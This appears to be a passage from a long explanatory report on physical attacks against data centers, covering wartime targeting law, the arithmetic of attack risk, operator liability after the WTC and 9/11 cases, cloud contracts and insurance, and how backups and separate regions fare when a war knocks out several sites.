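Suppose the bombing burns ten servers that held a town's only copy of its property records. A commander who followed the ICRC's approach and the restrictive reading would count only the servers, which the town can replace. Under the expansive reading, the commander would also count the loss of the irreplaceable records. The choice of reading hardly matters for a government that leaves the building's civilian contents out of the calculation altogether. It also matters less for the hospital, because a foreseeable death may count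 whether or not data is an object. The dispute mainly affects records whose loss ruins people without injuring them.

Treating data as an object would not always protect it. UNIDIR raises the possibility that military data could itself be a lawful target, which would give an enemy another reason to destroy part of the building that holds it.

### Would separating military work help?

A country at war must also protect civilians under its control from the effects of enemy attacks, as far as is feasible. Just Security's lawyers suggest it could keep military software out of commercial data centers or put it in separate buildings. Amazon already makes self-contained modular data centers for the US Department of Defense. If separation is impossible, a military could at least avoid using data centers that serve hospitals and banks.

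In the example, moving the air force to its own site would make the original building civilian again, and bombing it would be unlawful on every view. But the air force might lose access to the newest chips, which is a reason Israel gives for using commercial clouds, and it would become easier to find. South Korea's experience shows both a drawback and a benefit of separation. It brought more than a thousand military systems together in a dedicated data center, which North Korean hackers broke into in 2016. Rough reports that they took about 235 gigabytes of classified files, but according to Just Security, civilian data and services were unaffected.

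Separation also deters an attack only if the enemy knows about it and cares. An enemy that cannot tell which customers are in which building may not believe that the military has left, and one that wants to frighten investors or punish an American company has no reason to spare a building because it is civilian. Separation would still be worthwhile, because it would remove a lawful reason to bomb the hospital's data and make it harder for an attacker to claim an honest mistake.

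## How likely is an attack, and is it worth planning for?

Nobody can reliably estimate the yearly probability of an attack on a particular data center, because there have been too few attacks and most of the damage came from one war. Operators can still decide what to prepare for, since some precautions are worthwhile even if the chance of an attack is tiny and others make sense only in or near a war zone.

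### Why the record is a poor guide

By early April 2026, four data centers in the Gulf had reportedly been damaged: three Amazon sites and an Oracle site in Dubai. The world has roughly 10,000 data centers, so the average chance of damage for the year was 0.04 percent, or one in 2,500. In July, missiles hit two Amazon sites in Bahrain. They add one or two sites to the total, depending on whether one of them was already counted after damage in March, and raise the average to 0.05 or 0.06 percent.

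Hardly any data center faced that average risk. In the United Arab Emirates, the March strikes disabled two of Amazon's three availability zones, while thousands of data centers on other continents faced no military threat. An operator in Dubai who relied on the average would have greatly underestimated the risk. The average also depends heavily on the year, since for military strikes on public clouds it would have been zero in every year before 2026.

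Zero would also have been a poor estimate, even though no known attack in the United States has put a data center out of service. If the true chance were 0.06 percent per site per year, about one year in twenty would still pass without such an attack on any of the country's roughly 5,000 sites, so a single quiet year cannot rule out a risk that high. Ten quiet years would lower the upper limit to about 0.006 percent, but only if the risk had stayed the same throughout. Anger about AI data centers is mostly recent, so the quiet years before it are weak evidence about the next ten.

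Trends are even harder to judge from a few cases. In *Correctly Assessing U.S. Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence*, Jensen and Cooter (2025) criticised CSIS for using five plots and attacks over about seven months to claim that left-wing terrorism was heading for historic highs. Attacks on data centers are rarer, so two or three more in a year could look like a trend.

The record is also incomplete. John Bekisz, the security consultant, said in Network World's *War in Middle East raises concerns about physical data center security* (2026) that intruders had got into data centers and that the press had not reported the incidents. He said these cases were exceptions and did no real harm. Counts of minor incidents are therefore probably too low, though a company would struggle to hide the destruction of a building.

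### One site and a fleet

Suppose, purely for illustration, that every data center has a 0.1 percent chance of being attacked in any given year. A company with one site would have about a 3 percent chance of an attack in thirty years, and its managers might reasonably focus on other risks. For a company with 300 sites, the chance that none is attacked in a given year is 0.999 to the 300th power, or about 74 percent, so the chance that at least one is attacked is about 26 percent. Over ten years that chance rises to about 95 percent.

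The manager of one building and the head of security for the whole company can therefore agree about the risk but disagree about planning. Cloud companies, insurers and governments are all in the same position as the head of security.

This calculation assumes that attacks on different sites are independent, which is often wrong in a war. Suppose the 300 sites stand in 30 groups of ten, and any attack hits a whole group. The chance of at least one attack in a year falls to about 3 percent, but the company would then lose ten sites at once, so it still loses 0.3 sites a year on average. The damage would be even worse if the company kept its backups in the same group.

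### Expected loss and the cost of protection

The expected yearly loss from an attack is the chance of one in a given year multiplied by the damage it would do. If an attack would cost $200 million and has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $200,000 a year. A precaution pays for itself if it costs less per year than the expected loss it prevents.

Nobody knows the yearly chance of an attack, so it is easier to work out how high it would have to be for a precaution to be worth buying. This break-even chance is the precaution's yearly cost divided by the loss it would prevent in an attack. The figures in this table are also invented.

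| Precaution | Yearly cost | Loss prevented in an attack | Break-even yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant copy of records that nobody could replace | $20,000 | $100 million | 0.02 percent |
| Distant copy of records that staff could rebuild | $20,000 | $2 million | 1 percent |
| Better fences, cameras and guards | $1 million | $100 million | 1 percent |
| Heavy structural protection | $20 million | $400 million | 5 percent |

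The two copies cost the same, but the first is worth buying even if the risk is one-fiftieth as high, because it prevents a permanent loss. The first copy also protects the records against accidents, so its owner should compare 0.02 percent with the combined chance of attack, fire, flood and anything else that could destroy the original. In 2025 a battery caught fire as workers removed it from a South Korean government data center. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that the fire permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data. A distant copy would have been as useful in South Korea as in Bahrain.

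In this example, heavy protection would make sense only at a site with at least a 5 percent chance of attack each year. A site in the Gulf might face that risk during a war, but one in Ohio almost certainly does not. UNIDIR warns that large data centers are extremely costly to secure against military attack. Bekisz told Jones that few companies are building underground, while many choose security features according to the risk at each location, which is roughly consistent with this calculation.

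Expected loss understates a risk when the damage could be ruinous. A 0.04 percent annual chance of losing $100 million has the same expected cost as a certain bill of $40,000 a year. A company worth $100 million should not treat the two as equal, because it could pay the bill every year but would not survive the loss. It could sensibly pay somewhat more than $40,000 a year to avoid the risk, for the same reason that people insure their houses.

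The cost per customer also rises when many customers lose service at once. If one of ten hospitals in a city loses its computers, it can send patients to the other nine, and the disruption might cost $1 million. If all ten rent from the same data center and lose their computers on the same day, they have nowhere to send patients, and the total might be $50 million, rather than the $10 million that ten separate outages would cost. A hospital that considers only its own outage will underestimate the danger, and so will a data center operator that considers only its own building and lost rent.

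### Ordinary failures are far more common

The best argument against spending much on preparing for attacks is that other things go wrong so often. In the annual survey by the Uptime Institute, which certifies and studies data centers, 47 percent of operators said their organisation had suffered an outage with a noticeable impact in the past three years (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026, *Global Data Center Survey 2026*). About a tenth of those outages were serious or severe. That is roughly 1.6 percent of organisations a year, about forty times the 0.04 percent for the Gulf attacks, though an organisation may have several sites.

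Power faults caused 56 percent of the most recent outages, and physical attack does not appear among the published causes. It is also absent from the institute's list of ten major outages in 2025. Software and configuration errors caused four of those, ransomware three, fires two and a cooling failure one.

An operator with an unreliable generator should therefore fix it before preparing for arson. Better management may be the best investment, since 89 percent of those who had suffered an outage said better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it.

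But these figures would miss some attacks. The institute's database of public outages includes only failures that users noticed, so it might leave out even a major fire at a data center that had not yet opened. It could easily omit the arson at the unfinished site in Meudon.

Frequency also doesn't measure how long outages last. The institute found that 55 percent of publicly reported outages in 2025 ended within 12 hours, but Amazon's Bahrain region was still down five months after it failed. If a serious ordinary outage lasts a day and has a 1.6 percent chance of happening each year, it causes an average of about 23 minutes of downtime annually. If an attack closes a site for 200 days and has a 0.04 percent annual chance, the average is nearly two hours. With a tenth of that chance, which is still a high estimate for most peaceful places, the average falls to less than 12 minutes. On these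 assumptions, ordinary failures cause more downtime than attacks in a peaceful country, but attacks may cause more in the Gulf.

### Would anyone attack from the air in the United States?

Network World put the chance of a drone attack on an American data center at "extremely low but not impossible". Bekisz said air attacks were not the real threat. His clients' most common concern is insiders, meaning anyone with permission to be in the building.

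Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment is more worried. He told Bisnow that cheap drones make an attack from inside the United States or a nearby country a very real threat. Kahn reports that Winter-Levy also expects physical attacks to become more common as AI becomes more important, and not only in the Middle East. Bisnow points out that Ukraine has hit targets deep inside Russia, partly with short-range drones it had smuggled in, so distance from the front does not fully protect a country at war.

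These views differ less than they seem to, because Bekisz was advising companies on what to worry about now, while Winter-Levy was discussing what might happen in a future war. Neither gave a probability. Ukraine's and Russia's experience is a poor guide to the risk at an American site in peacetime, since the two countries were already fighting a full-scale war.

On December 2, 2026, Warwick (2026) reported in *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers* that Iran's security chief had threatened to strike AI data centers if the war with the United States resumed. This is the closest thing to a current warning. Iran has already carried out such a threat in the Gulf, so the warning is much more credible for sites there than for sites in America.

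### Threats online

Some Americans responded to the Iranian threat by sending in the addresses of data centers they disliked. This was reckless, but it is weak evidence that they would plan an attack, because posting an address takes a few seconds and people do it as a joke or to show how angry they are.

The Soufan Center has surveyed online hostility to AI twice. *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) reported that threats to sabotage data centers had multiplied over the previous year. Six months later, *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) described the number of violent comments as "small but growing". Neither brief gives the number of threats or the share that led to an attack, but the known attacks are so few that the share must be tiny.

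Attitudes are also a weak guide to how likely an attack is. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study that linked fear of technology to support for political violence among American adults. But people who tell a researcher that violence is justified hardly ever commit any.

The surveys are still useful because they show which grievances are spreading and who is receiving threats, including local officials who have no guards. Two attacks on people followed in April 2026, five months after the first survey. The risk firm RANE had written in September 2025 that an assassination attempt over AI was only a matter of time, and seven months later a man threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home. Both warnings look good in hindsight, but neither gave a date or a probability, which made them very hard to prove wrong.

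According to the Soufan Center, the suspect's posts had shifted from an interest in AI safety to praise for martyrdom. Such a shift is much easier to see after an arrest than among thousands of angry posts beforehand. An operator should report a specific threat to the police but should not use the number of angry comments to estimate the probability of an attack.

### Who gains from alarm

The public record does not come close to supporting the claim in Skopenow (2026) that data centers are some of the "most attacked" infrastructure in the world. Non-state attackers have hit power lines and substations far more often than data centers, and in Ukraine and the Gulf many other kinds of target have also been attacked far more often. Skopenow sells intelligence software, and companies that sell security have a reason to make the danger sound large.

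Other figures mostly measure worry. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), an executive at Salute, which provides security staff to data centers, described "an incredible uptick" in inquiries. In a 2026 survey by the trade association AFCOM, 61 percent of respondents ranked human threats among their top concerns, just ahead of ransomware at 58 percent. But "human threats" included careless or dishonest employees as well as outside attackers. In the same survey, 84 percent had changed their physical security requirements in the past one to two years. Many of them may have had good reasons, but these changes don't show how often attacks happen.

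The case for planning does not depend on vendors, though. Bekisz works for a security consultancy but played down the threat from the air. The strongest evidence came from Amazon, which told customers that it could not restore some of their data, although it had a strong incentive to understate the damage.

### Which attacks are foreseeable, and where?

A risk is foreseeable if a reasonable operator or government should expect it to be possible and plan for it, even if nobody can say when or where it will happen. It doesn't have to be probable, which means more likely than not. With the invented 0.1 percent chance, an attack on any one site is very improbable, but a company with 300 sites should have a plan for one. Courts apply their own tests of foreseeability when deciding who is liable.

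Arson and sabotage of power or communications lines are foreseeable at almost any data center in Europe or North America, including one under construction. The fire in Meudon disproves the claim in Security On Screen's *Global Situational Awareness* that data centers outside the Middle East are not physically threatened. The motive hardly matters to an operator, who loses power whether the saboteur hates AI or wants to rob a shop. An attack of this kind remains improbable at any one site, but at least one more across the two continents seems probable in the next year or two, given how many there have been since 2025. RANE considers property damage the most likely form of anti-AI violence and thinks mass-casualty attacks are unlikely.

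The threat from small drones flown by individuals or small groups is harder to judge. American power plants reported more than 13,000 unauthorised drone incursions in 2024, according to Autonomy Global's *Drone Threat to Data Centers*. An incursion may just be a hobbyist taking pictures, so the figure shows that unauthorised flights are common but doesn't show that the pilots mean harm. Such flights over data centers are therefore foreseeable, and staff should know whom to call. A deliberate drone attack in a peaceful country is possible, but the evidence does not yet justify expensive defences against one at an ordinary site.

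Military strikes are foreseeable wherever a state at war, or close to it, can reach data centers that matter to its enemy. A commentator quoted in The Week's *Data centers* said that before 2026 the security terms of the Gulf's big AI deals mostly dealt with keeping advanced chips away from China, and that none considered missiles hitting the buildings. Anyone building there now has to consider that risk. If the war resumes, another strike on a Gulf data center is probable, because Iran attacked such sites in March, April and July and has threatened to do so again. Strikes in northern Europe or Taiwan are foreseeable only as part of a larger war, but operators there should still consider that possibility before choosing a site, because they cannot move a data center once a war has started. Planning for a military strike on the American mainland is a job for national defence planners, and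 an ordinary operator would do better to spend its money on generators, guards and distant copies of its data.

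## Is an operator liable for an attack it could foresee, and who bears the loss?

An operator that should have planned for an attack is not automatically liable to everyone the attack harms. In American law, a person suing for negligence must show that the operator owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. Foreseeability affects duty and causation, but a claim can fail on any of these points. Most people who lose money when a data center fails also have a contract with a cloud company, and that contract usually limits what they can recover.

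### When must an owner guard against other people's crimes?

Courts are reluctant to make one person pay for another's crime. New York's highest court refused to make gun manufacturers liable to shooting victims because too many people stood between the factory and the crime. Landowners are an exception. They must take reasonable care to protect tenants and visitors from foreseeable crimes on the premises, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York explained in *In Re September 11 Litigation* (2003). Reasonable care depends on how likely an injury is, how serious it would be, and how hard it would be to prevent. This is close to comparing expected loss with the cost of protection.

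American courts disagree about when a crime is foreseeable. Some look for earlier similar crimes on or near the property, while others consider all the circumstances. Suppose nobody has attacked a certain data center, but an arsonist recently burned another company's site forty miles away and the FBI has warned local operators to expect more fires. A second arsonist then walks through a gate with a broken lock and starts a fire that injures a visiting technician. A court that required earlier incidents at the site would probably find for the operator. A court that considered all the circumstances would count the earlier fire, the warning and the broken lock.

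Owners can predict their liability more easily under the narrower test, but the first victim at any site gets nothing. The broader test is fairer to that victim, although almost any crime can look foreseeable afterward. The choice matters more for data centers than for bars or parking lots, because hardly any data center has been attacked before.

### The 1993 World Trade Center bombing

The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, a public agency, ran the World Trade Center. In 1984 an internal report called the complex a prime target for terrorists and its parking lots highly susceptible to car bombs. A consultant wrote in 1985 that bombing attempts were "probable" and recommended screening vehicles. The agency kept the garage open to the public. On February 26, 1993, terrorists detonated a van bomb there, killing six people.

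Besides those warnings, the agency had received more reassuring advice, according to Judge Jones (2011), in *Matter of World Trade Ctr. Bombing Litig*. Its own planning office considered a car bomb in the garage and rated the risk low. Another consultant considered ending public parking but did not recommend it, because of the cost. In 1991 an engineering firm scored parts of the complex for vulnerability from 0 to 350, giving the public concourse 350 and the garage 7. Of roughly 350 bomb threats and scares between 1983 and 1992, only two concerned the garage, and neither involved a vehicle bomb. The agency therefore concentrated its guards in the crowded areas, though it also added cameras, alarms and patrols in the garage.

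The 1993 World Trade Center bombing led to 174 lawsuits by 648 plaintiffs. In 2005 a jury found that the Port Authority had negligently failed to keep its garage reasonably safe, and assigned it 68 percent of the legal fault and the terrorists 32 percent. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 2008. It rejected the argument that the attack was unforeseeable because the site had never had a similar one, saying the law required "notice, not history".

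New York's highest court reversed that decision in 2011 by a vote of 4 to 3. Judge Jones wrote for the majority that the agency's security work amounted to police protection. The agency had its own police force, exchanged intelligence with the FBI, and had to decide where to send a limited number of officers. Public bodies in New York are immune from liability for that kind of decision, even a negligent one. One victim, Antonio Ruiz, lost an award of $824,100 as a result. The dissenting judges thought the agency had run the garage much as a private landlord would.

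A private data center operator could not claim this immunity. It would have to defend its decisions on their merits, and a judge might find the 2008 reasoning about notice persuasive even though the higher court reversed the result. But the 2011 ruling could also help operators, because the majority distinguished counterterrorism planning from the safety precautions required of every reasonable landowner. A company could argue that the law expects it to repair locks and monitor its gates, but not to gather intelligence on possible attackers.

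The case also shows that an owner's paperwork can become evidence. The Port Authority tried to keep its security reports from the plaintiffs, but a court made it hand over the documents about the garage under a confidentiality order. Declining to commission such reports to avoid creating evidence would probably be a mistake, because an operator can receive notice in other ways. Bloomberg Government reported in April 2026 that the FBI had increased its outreach to data center owners about physical and digital threats. A general briefing is much weaker notice than a report about one garage, but an operator that had received one would struggle to claim it was unaware of the danger. A written record of why managers adopted one measure and rejected another may help show that they took reasonable care.

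Courts also tend to compare a defendant with others in its industry. That comparison gives courts little independent guidance here because data center owners have mostly set their own security requirements, according to Bloomberg Government.

### The September 11 lawsuits

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, about seventy injured people and representatives of the dead sued the airlines instead of applying to a compensation fund set up by Congress. Ten organisations whose property was damaged also sued. The airlines argued that they owed no duty to people on the ground, because terrorists had never before used a hijacked airliner to destroy a building. Judge Alvin Hellerstein rejected that argument in 2003. He reasoned that the airlines screened passengers to prevent hijackings, and that a hijacked plane might well crash and kill people below. The airlines could therefore owe those people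 a duty without having foreseen the hijackers' plan or which buildings they would hit.

This reasoning applies only when the harm is of the kind the precaution was meant to prevent, though it can happen in an unexpected way. Hellerstein illustrated this limit with an earlier case in which gas station attendants let a customer leave the engine running while filling the tank, and the car rolled backward into someone. The station was not liable, because drivers have to switch off their engines to prevent fires and explosions, not to stop cars from rolling.

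A data center company's position is closer to that of the World Trade Center's owners and operators. The plaintiffs argued that better fireproofing, escape routes and evacuation plans would have let more people get out after the planes hit. Hellerstein allowed these claims to continue because owners must take reasonable precautions against fire, even when criminals start it. A deliberate crime usually breaks the chain of causation, but not if the defendant could reasonably have foreseen it, so the terrorists' crime did not necessarily rule out liability.

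A data center operator with a defective fire alarm therefore could not simply blame the arsonist, because it should have had a working alarm in case of an electrical fault anyway.

The 2003 decision addressed only whether the lawsuits could continue, so Hellerstein had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true and did not find anyone negligent. Congress had also capped the defendants' liability at the limits of their insurance, which eased the worry about unlimited claims. Data center operators have no such cap. Steptoe's *Judge Hellerstein Rules United Not Liable for World Trade Center Tower 7* reports that he later found United Airlines owed no duty over the collapse of 7 World Trade Center, which had been struck by debris from one of the towers. A company that can foresee some harm from an attack therefore does not necessarily owe a duty to everyone the attack affects.

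Property owners may also recover less than they expect. The companies that leased the World Trade Center had already collected $4.9 billion from insurers when they sought more from the aviation companies (Neumeister, 2013, *Judge to mull if airlines owe WTC owners over 9/11*). The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, limited any damages to the lost value of their leases, excluding the cost of rebuilding. A data center company that leased its building and sued a careless security contractor could face a similar limit.

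### When the attacker is an army

A claimant could easily show that an operator in the Gulf should have foreseen any strike after March 1, 2026, but would find it harder to show what the operator should have done about it. A court is unlikely to expect a company to shoot down missiles, and Brian Levine, a former cybercrime prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that data centers can do very little to protect themselves against bombing from the air.

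A court might expect a company to limit the harm from an attack. If a missile injured a contractor because managers had ignored an evacuation order or locked an emergency exit, the contractor's claim would resemble the ones against the World Trade Center's owners. A Gulf court would apply its own law, and the New York cases would not bind it.

Cloud customers have a different problem because they usually lose money or data and are not injured. Two separate accidents in Manhattan, the collapse of a building and of a construction elevator, closed busy streets for about two weeks. New York's highest court let people sue for injury or property damage but not for lost business alone, because otherwise the number of claims would have had no clear limit. Under that rule, a shop that could not take card payments after an attack on a data center would probably have no negligence claim. Whether destroyed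 records count as damaged property is less certain, and the customer's contract may settle the matter first.

### What the contract promises

In a standard cloud contract, the provider usually promises that a service will be available for a set percentage of each month. At 99.99 percent, the service can be down for about four minutes in a 30-day month. A provider that misses the target normally owes a credit on the customer's bill, which may be as much as the whole month's charge but does not cover lost sales.

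Most contracts also cap the provider's total liability, often at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and many exclude lost profits and lost data. Suppose a clinic pays $2,000 a month and loses patient records that will cost $300,000 to reconstruct. With a twelve-month cap, it could recover at most $24,000, even if the provider was at fault. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, but a clinic generally has to accept the standard ones.

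A clinic that loses its data in an attack on a data center may recover nothing from its provider if their contract has a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an event outside its control, such as a war or an earthquake, prevents it from doing what it promised. The provider still has to show that the event caused the failure. If the provider had sold the clinic a second copy in another country but never made that copy, a missile strike on the first would be a weak defense.

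Foreseeability can matter here too, depending on how the clause is worded. A clause that expressly lists war may protect the provider even if the war was foreseeable, because the parties agreed who would bear that risk. A provider that signed a Gulf contract after March 2026 will find it harder to rely on a clause that covers only unforeseeable events.

Customers are normally responsible for their own remote backups, as TeleGeography notes in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. In keeping with this, AWS told customers in the UAE in an April 30 notice to use remote backups to restore anything they could not reach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. This did not help customers who had no remote backups. AWS describes its zones as protection against local faults, though a business that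 had paid for copies in two Bahrain zones might feel misled.

### What AWS gave its customers

AWS waived all usage charges in its UAE region for March 2026 without customers having to ask. *Amazon stuck with months of repairs after drone strikes on data centers* (2026) reports an estimated cost of $150 million. The waiver and the later suspension of billing were generous by industry standards, since credits usually depend on how far a service fell short. But they only spared customers from paying for a service that was badly disrupted or unavailable, and did not compensate them for lost sales, lost records or emergency moves to other regions.

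The sum was less than half a percent of AWS's second-quarter revenue. AWS also told customers that, because of the waiver, their March usage in the region would no longer appear in their cost reports. A business that wanted to show an insurer what it had been running might therefore have to find other evidence.

### Which insurance policy pays?

Ordinary property insurance pays for physical damage and often for income lost during repairs. Builder's risk insurance is the equivalent for a site under construction, such as the one burned in Meudon. Depending on its wording, it can cover equipment in storage or in transit and the cost of a late opening, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key Insurance Coverage Considerations for AI Data Centers*. Standard commercial property policies typically exclude terrorism, war and warlike activity, so companies must buy separate cover for them, according to the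 insurance broker Lockton's *Physical damage and business interruption*.

The motive for an attack can affect which policy pays. Sabotage and terrorism insurance generally covers only attacks with a clear political, ideological or religious motive. War insurance covers military conflict. Political violence insurance can cover riots, terrorism and war in one policy. The table gives the likely result for the same damage to one data center, but a policy's exact wording could change any of these results.

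| Cause of the damage | Ordinary property | Sabotage and terrorism | Political violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former employee with a grudge | Probably pays | Probably refuses | May pay for malicious damage |
| Anti-technology extremists | May refuse if it excludes terrorism | Probably pays | Probably pays |
| Arsonist secretly hired by a foreign state | Open to dispute | Open to dispute | Most likely of the three to pay |
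| Missile fired in a war | Usually refuses | Usually refuses | Pays if the policy includes war |

An operator with both terrorism and property insurance could still wait years for its money if nobody can establish why someone attacked a substation or a data center. The terrorism insurer may say there was no political motive, while the property insurer says there was. Deniable sabotage makes this worse. McGuireWoods' *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud* (2026) warns that some insurers may refuse to pay for cyberattacks by a state's alleged proxies even when nobody has proved that the state was involved. Physical sabotage could lead to the same dispute.

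Press reports after the March strikes gave little evidence for their claim that insurance had not covered Amazon's damage. Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers* relies on a remark to Forbes by Tom Harper, a data center specialist at the insurance broker Gallagher, that policies typically exclude war. Amazon may have bought war cover separately. S&P Global expected property damage in the Gulf to lead to claims under political violence and war policies. Some companies also have political risk insurance, which can cover war and the forced abandonment of assets, according to Covington's *Insurance Coverage Strategies for Losses Arising From the Middle East Conflict* (2026). That could help an operator that had to leave an undamaged building.

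Cloud customers have even less certain protection. Contingent business interruption insurance pays a company for income it loses when damage at a supplier stops the company's own work. But many businesses rent software from a company that rents from AWS, and McGuireWoods expects disputes about how direct a supplier has to be for the policy to apply. The customer's policy may also exclude war. Cyber insurance is unlikely to cover these losses either. Forrester's *When Cyber Insurance Meets Cyber War, Coverage Becomes Conditional* describes a widely used clause that excludes losses from war and from state-backed hacking connected to it.

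### State-backed terrorism insurance

Governments support terrorism insurance because one attack can cost more than insurers are willing to risk. In the United States, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover, and the federal government shares very large losses. The Treasury secretary must first certify the attack as terrorism, and can do so only if it caused more than $5 million in insured losses. Once insured losses across the industry pass $200 million, the government pays 80 percent of what each insurer owes above a deductible. The destruction of one large AI campus could easily exceed both thresholds, though the explosion at the Mesa substation would fall far short.

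The law applies to attacks within the United States, so it would not have helped with Amazon's buildings in the Gulf. For property insurance, it also excludes acts that are part of a war declared by Congress.

Britain's equivalent is Pool Re, which insurers and the government set up in 1993 after IRA bombings in London made terrorism cover hard to buy. Insurers pay premiums into a common fund, and the Treasury guarantees that the fund can meet its claims. The scheme excludes war, and the law behind it defines terrorism as acts by people connected with an organisation that uses force to overthrow or influence a government. That definition might not cover a lone arsonist who hated an AI company, or a group whose only quarrel was with the company.

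### What insurers have changed since March 2026

The price of war insurance in the Gulf rose twentyfold within about a month. Before the war, $100 million of cover against war and terrorism cost $250,000 a year, and by April 2 it cost $5 million, according to Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon, interviewed in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026). Before the insurer's own costs, the old premium would have covered one full $100 million claim every 400 years, and the new premium would cover one every 20 years. Prices also rise when few insurers are willing to sell, so these figures do not forecast how often Iran will strike.

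The amount of cover available fell just as sharply. Peiser said that a developer could once buy up to $3 billion of cover for a single data center, but that the most Aon could probably arrange in April was $100 million. The old maximum would have covered about 7 percent of Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion estimate for a one-gigawatt campus, and the new one would cover about a quarter of one percent.

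Insurers could not immediately raise the price of policies they had already sold. Peiser put these policies at about $50 billion across the Middle East and expected losses to exceed the $750 million insurers had lost in four years of war in Ukraine. Lockton later put losses from the Middle East conflict since February at about $2.1 billion and expected more claims for interrupted business. These figures cover refineries, hotels and other property as well as data centers.

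McGuireWoods wrote in May that insurance for data centers outside the Gulf was getting harder to buy and that insurers were adding exclusions. Some of these exclusions concern harm from generative AI rather than physical attack, and an operator could overlook them while negotiating war coverage. Brokers such as Marsh, which earn money from selling political violence insurance, now promote it for digital infrastructure. A company that wants protection against both arson and missiles does need broader coverage than an ordinary property policy provides.

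At the April limits, the owner of a large Gulf campus would bear almost all the cost of its destruction. Amazon could survive such a loss, but a smaller developer that borrowed to build might not. Lenders could also refuse to finance its project unless it bought more insurance than anyone was willing to sell.

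## Do copies and backup sites survive an attack?

Insurance can pay for a new building but cannot restore the only copy of a patient's records. Some Amazon customers in Bahrain, some OVHcloud customers in Strasbourg and about 191,000 South Korean officials permanently lost files because every copy was in the same building or region.

### What each copy protects against

Storage systems usually keep each file on several disks so that no data is lost if one fails, but a fire that destroys the building can destroy all of those disks, just as it can destroy the spare generators. A copy in a second availability zone should survive such a fire, and a copy in a second region should survive the loss of every zone in the first region.

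Live copies are much less useful against a mistake or an insider. Suppose an employee with a grudge deletes a hospital's appointment records at noon. The live copy in the other region repeats every change, so it loses the records within seconds. A backup from midnight still has them, apart from that morning's changes. AWS's *REL13-BP02 Use defined recovery strategies to meet the recovery objectives* warns that live copying does not protect against corrupted or destroyed data unless the customer can also go back to an earlier version.

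An offline backup is kept on tapes or disks that aren't connected to any network, so neither a hacker nor a faulty command can erase it. It is slow to restore and usually older than the other copies. A careful hospital would keep a live copy so it can keep working, and an offline backup in case someone ruins the live one. The offline backup should be in another town, because a fire that destroys the servers would also destroy tapes stored in the basement.

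### Recovery time and recovery point

Recovery time is how long a service may be down after a loss, and recovery point is how much recent data it may lose. Each organisation has to set its own targets for both, as AWS's *Business Continuity Plan (BCP)* says of recovery time.

Suppose a clinic copies its appointment system to another region every hour on the hour, and each copy takes ten minutes to arrive. Its managers will accept up to four hours without the system and the loss of up to one hour of bookings. A fire destroys the original at 2:50 p.m. The latest complete copy is from 2:00, so the clinic loses 50 minutes of changes. Staff spend 40 minutes finding out what happened and deciding to move, an hour and a half starting servers and loading the copy, and 50 minutes checking the system and redirecting patients to it. The system is back at 5:50, three hours after the fire, so the clinic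 has met both targets.

The clinic would have lost more if the fire had started at 3:09. The 3:00 copy would still have been on its way, so the clinic would have had to go back to the 2:00 copy and lose 69 minutes of bookings. A clinic that cannot lose more than an hour of bookings has to copy them more often than once an hour.

Faster recovery costs more, mainly because computers have to be kept ready in the other region. AWS describes four recovery methods. The costs and times below are made-up examples for a service that costs $100,000 a month to run.

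| Method | What waits in the other region | Extra monthly cost | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup and restore | Copies of the data and software | $3,000 | One day |
| Pilot light | A live database, with most other servers off | $15,000 | Two hours |
| Warm standby | A small working version of the whole service | $40,000 | 15 minutes |
| Active-active | A full second service that already handles customers | $100,000 | Almost none |

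AWS's *Disaster recovery options in the cloud* suggests that backup and restore may be enough for a well-designed service that loses one data center. It advises customers to consider the three faster methods for the loss of a region, though it adds that they can also recover from backups kept in another region. Backup and restore, the cheapest method, therefore saves most of the data, and the more expensive methods mainly make recovery faster.

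In the example, the most expensive method costs $97,000 a month more than the cheapest, or nearly $1.2 million a year, and saves about a day of downtime in a disaster. If the chance of losing the region is 0.1 percent a year, avoiding that day of downtime would have to be worth more than $1 billion to justify the expense on its own. It might be worth that much to a national payment system, and a second live site would also help with ordinary outages. A clinic would do better to buy distant backups and keep a paper appointment book for the day its systems are down.

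### The arithmetic of an attack

Suppose three zones each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If there is also a 0.1 percent chance of a single event, such as a war, that disables all three, the chance that all three fail rises to about 0.1001 percent, roughly a thousand times higher.

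Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent backups. Adding backups that the same event would disable hardly reduces the risk. A fourth zone would cut the risk from unrelated failures to one in a hundred million, but if the war would disable that zone too, the total risk stays at about 0.1 percent. A copy outside the war's reach does reduce the total. If a second region has its own, unrelated 0.1 percent chance of destruction, the chance of losing both regions falls back to about one in a million.

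Accidents can have common causes too, such as the software fault that spread through AWS's Virginia region in October 2025. But an enemy can choose the next target. A fire in one zone hardly raises the chance of a fire in another zone 50 km away, whereas an enemy who has hit one zone and wants to disable the region has a strong reason to attack the next.

Slow repairs make this worse. Suppose each zone has a 0.1 percent chance of failing on any given day. If repairing a damaged zone takes one day, the chance that a particular second zone fails in the meantime is 0.1 percent. If the repair takes thirty days, the chance is about 3 percent. AWS had not restored its first damaged zone in Bahrain when the second failed in April. The war was still going on, so the daily risk was presumably far higher than 0.1 percent.

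The same enemy can also attack two regions. A company with one copy in the UAE and another in Bahrain would have followed the usual advice to use more than one region, yet Iran damaged both regions within about a day.

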